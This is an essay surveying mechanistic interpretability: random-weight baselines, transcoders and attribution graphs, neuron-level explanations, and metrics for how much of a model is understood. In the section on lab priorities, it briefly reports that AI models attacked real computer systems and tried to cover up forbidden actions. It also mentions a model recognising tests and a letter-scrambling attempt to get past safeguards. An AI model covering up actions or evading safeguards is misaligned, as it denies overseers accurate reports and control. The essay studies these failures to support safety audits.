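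A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth kind found 43 percent. These results are worrying for anyone looking for the mechanism behind a rare behaviour.

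Researchers are starting to use controls like these to test the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes autoencoders with random weights, one with its feature directions shuffled, and a perfect one built from the known features. A useful benchmark should rank the perfect one first and the others near the bottom.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 regions and the usual 5 percent threshold, about 500 would pass by chance.

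Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that neural network research has the same problem. They ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. They list similar findings for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction, which can all produce explanations of random networks.

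The analogy is inexact because the salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, whereas a random network does hold information about its input, so detecting it with a probe isn't a statistical error. The mistake is concluding that the network learned to represent sentiment. Correcting for the number of tests, which was enough for the salmon, wouldn't prevent that mistake. Méloux and colleagues say the problem arises because several incompatible explanations can fit the same data.

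They propose treating an explanation as an estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is a network with the same design and random weights, analysed in the same way. When they applied this test to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. They rightly call it a very low bar, because a random network can't do the task, so beating it shows only that training made a difference. Comparing the explanation with a rival account of how the trained network does the task would be a harder test, though it wouldn't rule out rivals that nobody has thought of.

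### Why these mistakes were easy to make

In the BERT case, people drew conclusions from ten sentences out of more than 160,000. Morcos and Leavitt had warned the year before that judging examples by eye encourages cherry-picking, even when nobody intends it, and lets researchers see what they already believe. They recommend testing whether an explanation helps people predict what a network will do. In tests of this kind, saliency maps didn't improve people's predictions in one experiment and helped only slightly in another.

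Missing baselines are harder to excuse, because researchers published the random-weights test for saliency maps in 2018. Seven years later, Heap and colleagues still had to argue for making it routine. A partly random autoencoder can score 0.87, so readers who aren't shown that baseline may overrate such a score.

Causal tests avoid some of these errors but introduce others. A patch can create the effect it is supposed to measure, as in the three-unit network, and self-repair can hide a real effect. Both happen because the intervention puts the network in a state it wouldn't otherwise reach.

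The work on facts went wrong at a later step, when researchers inferred function from location. Restoring an activation showed where information about a fact was present, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the nearby weights stored the fact and were the place to change it. Each of those claims needs its own experiment. The same caution applies to editing a model based on a circuit.

No single control would have caught all of these mistakes. Testing on new data revealed the mistake about the BERT neurons, but the MLP direction in GPT-2 still worked on new names and templates. A test with random weights would have revealed the problem with that direction, but not that fact editing works in the wrong layers. Comparing a part with the whole reveals the problem with the MLP direction, but not with its three-unit counterpart. Researchers who want to rule out an illusion therefore have to run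 several controls, and to choose them they need some idea of how the result might be wrong.

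## How much of a large model's behaviour have circuits explained?

Nobody has measured what share of a large model's behaviours have a tested explanation. The nearest published figure comes from Anthropic, whose researchers got what they called satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even on those they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. Much higher figures in other work, such as 90 percent of neurons, are counts of the readable parts of a model rather than of explained behaviours.

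Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and whole MLPs in small models. In larger models, researchers usually want finer units, because a single head or MLP contributes to many unrelated tasks.

### Replacing the parts that are hard to read

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe what an activation contains at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input, using a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders.

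Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a whole model at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and D₁ₗ holds the learned weights from those features to layer ℓ. Training penalises the gap between the predicted and real outputs, as well as the amount of feature activity. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. On an average token, 88 features were active in the test model and 235 in Haiku. The reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent in the test model and 21.7 percent in Haiku.

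Substituting these features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention layers. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's 50 percent of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. But the test also excluded the original model's mistakes, which the IOI circuits reproduced worst.

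### From one prompt to an attribution graph

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt, and then build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values it used.
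2. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the original's output.
3. Calculate the edges. An edge's strength is the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the later one, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.
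4. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The explanation also stops at the error terms, because they feed into later features but have no inputs that researchers could trace back.

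Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt's tokens. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error term. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Errors therefore account for nearly 40 percent of the influence on the output in the better graph.

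### What the graphs have explained

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

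The researchers then intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the feature labels and groups before these experiments, so they couldn't adjust the labels or groups to fit the results. This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step for this prompt, though it doesn't show how much of the answer normally comes through the shortcut.

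Other case studies concerned arithmetic, refusals and planning ahead in rhyming poems. Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the successes and warn that they are a biased sample. The figure of a quarter is their rough impression, not a pass rate on a fixed test. It covers prompts the team chose to try, so the share for questions people actually ask could be higher or lower.

Some of the failures result from fixing the attention weights. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active just after "(B)", but doesn't show why the model chose that option, because the choice is made through attention. In another case, a user asks for a program that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters of the request to get past safeguards, and Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are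 error terms, so researchers can't find out how the model recognised the request. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text like this, which people trying to evade safeguards will often write.

The labels can be wrong too. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples. For instance, they had labelled one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can plot a refusal feature on every possible request, so similar mistakes in its label would be harder to find.

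### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, by ablating features in the original model and comparing the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

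Replacement models are much less reliable about the size of an effect, especially far downstream. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over more layers, and the predicted sizes could be badly wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but, if anything, predicted the effects of interventions slightly worse, so a closer match to a model's activations does not guarantee a closer match to its mechanism.

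The checks in the case studies are also more lenient than they may look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, kept attention fixed, and reported results for the range of layers where the effect was largest. Within that range, the procedure holds activations at set values, which makes some of the agreement with the graph automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, where agreement isn't automatic.

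Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within an hour or two. But they caution against relying on it for safety audits. If a search for dangerous reasoning found nothing, they would regard that as very modest evidence of safety, since the method could easily have missed such reasoning.

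### One refusal feature

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), a set of preliminary findings, includes a study that examined attention directly. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, Haiku answered 62 correctly (48.1 percent).

They first checked whether the model still had the right answer. A feature that marks correct answers was usually still more active on the right option, though less so than before. The failure came later, in attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. There, a feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted with harm-detecting features, which lowered the heads' attention to the right answer. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the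 average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had no notable interaction with the correct-answer features, although such an interaction would have been the more obvious explanation.

Suppressing this one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent, or 120 right answers. Suppressing it only where it affects the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. This is strong evidence that the feature can control the behaviour on these questions, and that its effect passes through attention. The size of the original drop in accuracy is also consistent with this. Guessing between two options gives 50 percent, so the model wasn't reliably choosing wrong answers, as it might if it were deliberately misleading the user, but behaved more as if it had lost access to the right answer.

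However, the 93 percent measures how often one intervention restores the right answer, not how much of the model's computation the explanation reproduces, so it isn't a faithfulness score. Another intervention suggests the explanation is incomplete. If harm detection on the correct option causes the problem, suppressing the harm feature there should fix it, but this didn't work consistently. Making the wrong option seem more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81 percent. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers hadn't worked out.

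The study also doesn't explain refusals in general. The researchers found similar interactions when users describe medical symptoms or ask for help with fraud, but these were starting points for further work. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

### Training a model to be readable

A replacement model may work differently from the original, so some researchers have tried to make the original readable instead. OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the paper's sparsest models, so each neuron has few connections and computations are easier to trace. The circuits still fell short of causal scrubbing's standards.

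The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

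The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is as small as a single neuron and an edge is a single weight. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks. Mean-ablating only the circuits severely damaged it, so the circuits were sufficient and necessary under this kind of ablation.

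The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few. Both the circuit and the full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a score on familiar prompts, because the prediction concerned inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

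The researchers studied only three circuits this closely. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models have an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model, although a single weight can be part of several circuits.

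If the total number of weights is held constant, making more of them zero worsens the model's predictions. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but OpenAI's researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

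One proposal is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. In early tests, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which sharply raised the ordinary model's probability of writing a single quotation mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. It might be practical to train a sparse model limited to an important subject such as deception or refusal, but nobody has yet reported a circuit for either using this method.

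### The case for ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed unreadable, with many responding to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over many neurons. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provided the earliest and best evidence about behaviour in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. On questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and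 could change the answer by altering those neurons.

Goodfire made the broader claims that autumn. The company sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that models are readable. A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

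Cammarata thinks neurons with seemingly unrelated jobs usually started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job, and Cammarata warns against relying on any one score.

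Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, later studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of neuron activations on each token and ablated the rest, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

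That accuracy is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the description is wrong about 5 percent of the others, there would be about 50 false alarms for every passage where the neuron fires.

Tigges and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, because theirs was causal. They ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could repair. This supports the descriptions, but simulating one neuron leaves the rest of the model intact. The transcoder results suggest that errors would build up if researchers replaced many neurons with their descriptions at once.

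*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shared outputs like this may explain why some neurons' meanings seemed to change with the dataset, as in the BERT illusion. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

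In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Using neurons to steer a model worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

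### Readable parts and tested explanations

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. To keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5 percent. But the largest has many more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. Goodfire's figure also left out an MLP in its model that processes every token, which the researchers didn't ablate. These results suggest that a full explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow, though they don't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable.

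Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that the field set out to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters which texts researchers use. A small average rise in loss on ordinary text can hide rare failures, and so can a high faithfulness score.

Even if both critics are wrong, describing individual neurons isn't enough to explain a model's behaviour. Suppose researchers can describe 97 percent of a model's neurons and want to know why it refuses some requests and not others. They still have to find out which neurons matter on which requests, how these affect one another and what attention contributes, then test that account on new wording and on requests the model gets wrong. In a circuit of 100 neurons, about three would have no description, and those three might determine the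 model's response in a difficult case.

Good descriptions would make this work much easier, and automation could speed it up. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier system that found thousands of circuits in autoencoder features without anyone choosing the behaviours first. To measure coverage, someone would still have to test those circuits and work out what share of the model's behaviours they account for.

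### Two laboratories change direction

While some researchers were becoming more optimistic about reading whole networks, two of the leading teams gave that goal less priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment.

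In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tasks that researchers can check on today's models. His example was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested, where the simple method of adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex ones. Shlegeris had recommended a similar standard after causal scrubbing's disappointing results. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have either. That is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide soon whether a particular model is safe.

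Anthropic's interpretability team followed on December 3, 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those interact. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers may catch less by reading it. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

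Both reasons concern what safety work needs now, and neither implies that a complete explanation is impossible. The team also still plans basic research on how models think and generalise. But these two companies can look inside frontier models that outsiders can't, and fewer of the people with that access are now trying to explain such a model completely.

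## What score, on what share of behaviours, would show understanding?

A laboratory might support a claim to understand one of its models by reporting how closely its explanations match the model and what share of the model's behaviours they cover. Both percentages in a statement such as "We recover 90 percent of the loss on 95 percent of behaviours" depend on choices that are not stated, so the standard may be less demanding than it sounds.

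### Loss recovered and its zero point

To measure loss recovered, researchers put an explanation in place of the model, or of part of it, and see how much worse the predictions get. They then compare the damage with a baseline:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − explanation's loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on ordinary text and 3.78 with the explanation in place. One possible baseline guesses at random among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which gives a loss of 10.82. The explanation then scores 7.04 / 7.82 = 90 percent. A baseline that uses each token's frequency would do better. If its loss were 7.5, the same explanation would score 3.72 / 4.50 = 83 percent.

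A worse baseline always gives a higher score, and some common baselines are very bad. In its causal scrubbing work, Redwood Research used the model's loss after shuffling the right answers, which is higher than the loss from guessing sensibly without seeing the input. The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and someone with no explanation could only propose that the guesses are unrelated to the inputs. But they also warn that the percentage is mainly useful for comparing losses and means little as a fraction, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean that someone has explained 90 percent of the model.

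The model's loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 5.0 percent for the right token (e^−3.0). The explanation that scores 90 percent has a loss of 3.78, which corresponds to 2.3 percent, less than half the model's probability.

Most of the improvement over the baseline is also easy to achieve. The forum post *Dmitry's Koan* gives the example of an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. It recovers most of the loss, yet predicts text worse than GPT-1 or even much smaller transformers. Much of the difference between a capable model and a crude one is therefore near the top of the scale.

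### Comparing an explanation with a weaker model

A more informative measure is how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts as well as the original does with the explanation substituted in. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this measure in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream at one layer, about five sixths of the way through the network, then replaced the real activations with its reconstructions. This recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage, though, that even a poor explanation scores well by comparison. But the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

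In the earlier example, the explanation scores 90 percent but predicts much worse than the model, with a loss of 3.78 instead of 3.0. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. Getting from 3.78 to 3.0 then takes two such increases, since 3.78 × 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 2.99. At that rate, the explanation predicts only as well as a model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

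I think this is a better scale than loss recovered, but it has limits. The 10 percent figure is for one layer, and replacing several layers at once would probably do more damage. The comparison also shows how much ability the substitute has lost, but not which abilities. If a model can plan a cyberattack and its weaker predecessor couldn't, an explanation that performs like the predecessor may have left out the part that matters most for safety.

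People still have to say what the autoencoder's features mean before its reconstruction becomes a readable explanation. The EleutherAI study *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* tested this step by replacing one MLP with a transcoder and having a language model describe each of the transcoder's units. Another model then predicted each unit's activation from the description and the surrounding text. Running the network on these predictions raised the loss about as much as setting the transcoder's output to zero, so on a scale where zero ablation scores 0, the written explanation scored roughly 0, however good the transcoder's own reconstruction was. Tigges and colleagues later got better results from descriptions of ordinary neurons, but they simulated one neuron at a time.

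An explanation may not need to reach 100 percent. *Dmitry's Koan* asks whether a sufficiently demanding interpretation would have to account for every bit of noise that a model picked up in training, and treats that extreme as silly. Redwood Research compared average losses for a similar reason, because comparing complete output distributions would have required researchers to explain the noisy behaviour of a random network that does nothing interesting. But a rare mechanism can look like noise until somebody traces it. The influence of the bone on GPT-2 small's IOI errors would have been easy to dismiss this way. So a laboratory can't decide that a shortfall of 2 percent is harmless without some idea of what is in it.

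### What coverage counts

Barez and colleagues propose a measure called behavioural coverage. For a behaviour B and a set of components S, it is the share of prompts on which ablating S has an effect of at least some threshold τ:

coverage(S, B) = share of prompts x in B with |effect of ablating S on x| ≥ τ

Coverage can reveal that a circuit matters on only some of the prompts. But a circuit can have high coverage even if nobody can explain what its components do. For example, ablating all the MLPs in a model would change nearly every answer, so the set of all MLPs would get almost full coverage. Coverage also depends on the threshold τ, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis and need calibrating by experiment.

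A claim to understand a whole model needs a different kind of coverage, the share of its behaviours that have a tested explanation. That share depends heavily on what counts as one behaviour. Suppose a laboratory has good explanations for the first two rows of this made-up list but not for the third:

| Behaviour | Share of prompts | Share of expected harm | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everyday questions | 80% | 5% | Yes |
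| Writing ordinary code | 19.9% | 25% | Yes |
| Responding to requests for help with attacks | 0.1% | 70% | No |

Coverage is 99.9 percent if the laboratory counts prompts, 67 percent if it counts behaviours and 30 percent if it weights behaviours by harm. If the laboratory split "answering everyday questions" into 100 separate behaviours, the 67 percent would rise to 99 percent (101 out of 102) without any new research. Such a split may be scientifically justified, since the circuits that Rai and colleagues found often didn't transfer between variants of one task. But a developer who writes the list and wants to pass has an incentive to divide the easy behaviours finely and group the hard ones together.

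Weighting by harm fits the purpose best, because people want to understand these models mainly to prevent harm. But someone would have to estimate how much harm each behaviour could do, including behaviours nobody has seen yet. Leaving an unexplained behaviour off the list also leaves it out of the total, which makes coverage look better than it is. An independent group could write the list, or software could propose behaviours by sorting a model's activations, but neither would guarantee a complete list.

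### What random sampling can rule out

Nobody can test an explanation on every prompt, so a laboratory would have to use a sample. Suppose it draws 3,000 cases at random and the explanation predicts the model's behaviour correctly in all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

An explanation that fails in 0.1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing every test. The laboratory can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the explanation fails in less than about 0.1 percent of cases. It can't claim a much lower failure rate, because an explanation that fails in 0.05 percent of cases would still have a 22 percent chance of passing every test.

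After n cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million cases. A single failure among the 3,000 cases would raise the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent. For a model that handles 10 million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 wrong predictions a day.

The bound is also an average over the prompts the laboratory sampled. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with an attack, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three of them, too few to show how well the explanation does on such prompts. Sampling 3,000 dangerous requests instead would fix this, if the laboratory knows how to find them.

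### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Instead of choosing a percentage, researchers can state what a good circuit should do and test whether it does so. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. The test allows a probability between 40 and 60 percent.
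- **Independence.** Once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any one connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits that others had published:

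| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python task | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits, whose mechanisms are known, passed every test, which is some evidence that the tests are fair. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. The researchers could remove about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's connections and 50 percent of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on how well each matched the model.

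A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. The equivalence and independence tests assume that a circuit is good, and it passes unless there is enough evidence against it. A small or noisy sample therefore makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often bad circuits pass. The equivalence test also ignores how far the circuit's score is from the model's on each prompt. The circuit in the earlier example favours the right name by 8, 6, −1 and −1 logits, while the model favours it by 3 every time. The circuit does better than the model on half of the prompts and worse on the other half, so a circuit that behaved like this on a larger sample would pass.

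The minimality test has a similar gap because it removes one connection at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with logic gates. Suppose a circuit combines three parts with XOR, two holding x₁ and one holding x₂. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any single part gives wrong answers, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that still outputs x₂.

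Shi and colleagues also offer more lenient tests that compare a circuit with random ones. In their main setup, the test must show with 95 percent confidence that the circuit is more faithful than at least 90 percent of random circuits, so it has to beat at least 96 out of 100. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model. The two circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, although they fall short of the ideal.

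Random circuits are a useful baseline because a model may still do well with many different parts missing. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles produced by collisions. A circuit of six attention heads scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of those sets scored at least as high as the circuit.

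### Whether two analysts would agree

The analyst must still choose the settings of a pass-or-fail test. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much those choices matter when companies document how their high-risk systems work, as the EU's AI Act requires. Such a document is of little use if another competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

Mahale set the analysis plan in advance and searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published code. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the mechanism spreads through the model. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1 percent of combinations, was that a distributed mechanism in the early layers produces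 the behaviour. The next, given by 28.5 percent, was that a sparse mechanism in the late layers does.

Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if one statement accounts for at least 80 to 95 percent of the combinations, depending on how much disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even if everyone had been required to use the same metric, 59.4 percent of pairs would still have disagreed. Among circuits of equal size, and with the claim about spread left out, 27 percent of pairs still differed on the layers. The searches did do better than chance, since the figure for random circuits was 38 percent.

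These results probably overstate how much careful analysts would disagree. The grid gives every published setting equal weight, though some are better than others. In more than half of the combinations no circuit met the threshold, and about half of the remaining ones used the same metric. The study also covers only one task in one small model. Frequent disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on any one analyst's result, though agreement wouldn't prove that a statement is true, because every analyst could make the same mistake.

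### Proofs as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding without an ablation baseline. Anyone can prove a model's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but that proof is enormous. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. An explanation is therefore good if it allows a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

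They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The researchers built 102 kinds of proof that used more or less of this explanation. Here are four of them, averaged over the models:

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
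|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how the head chooses and copies | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The method in the second row saves work because the researchers had to check only simple sequences, each containing at most three different numbers. They proved that the model must get a more complex sequence right if it gets certain simple ones right.

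To give a guarantee, a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. A false explanation can get a high faithfulness score on other tests, but in a valid proof it can only lead to a weak guarantee, not a false one. In one class of proofs that simplified the head's attention, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that the simplification fitted better.

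The method is also hard to scale because it assumes the worst case. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the individual errors were small, but the proof had to allow for these errors combining in the most damaging way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. If so, we could understand a large model fairly well and still have no short proof about it. They suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement and accepting arguments about what typically happens.

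*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later extended the method to small networks that learn operations from abstract algebra, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to their true accuracy. The proofs also gave evidence that earlier explanations of these networks were incomplete, and a test of understanding should be able to reveal such gaps.

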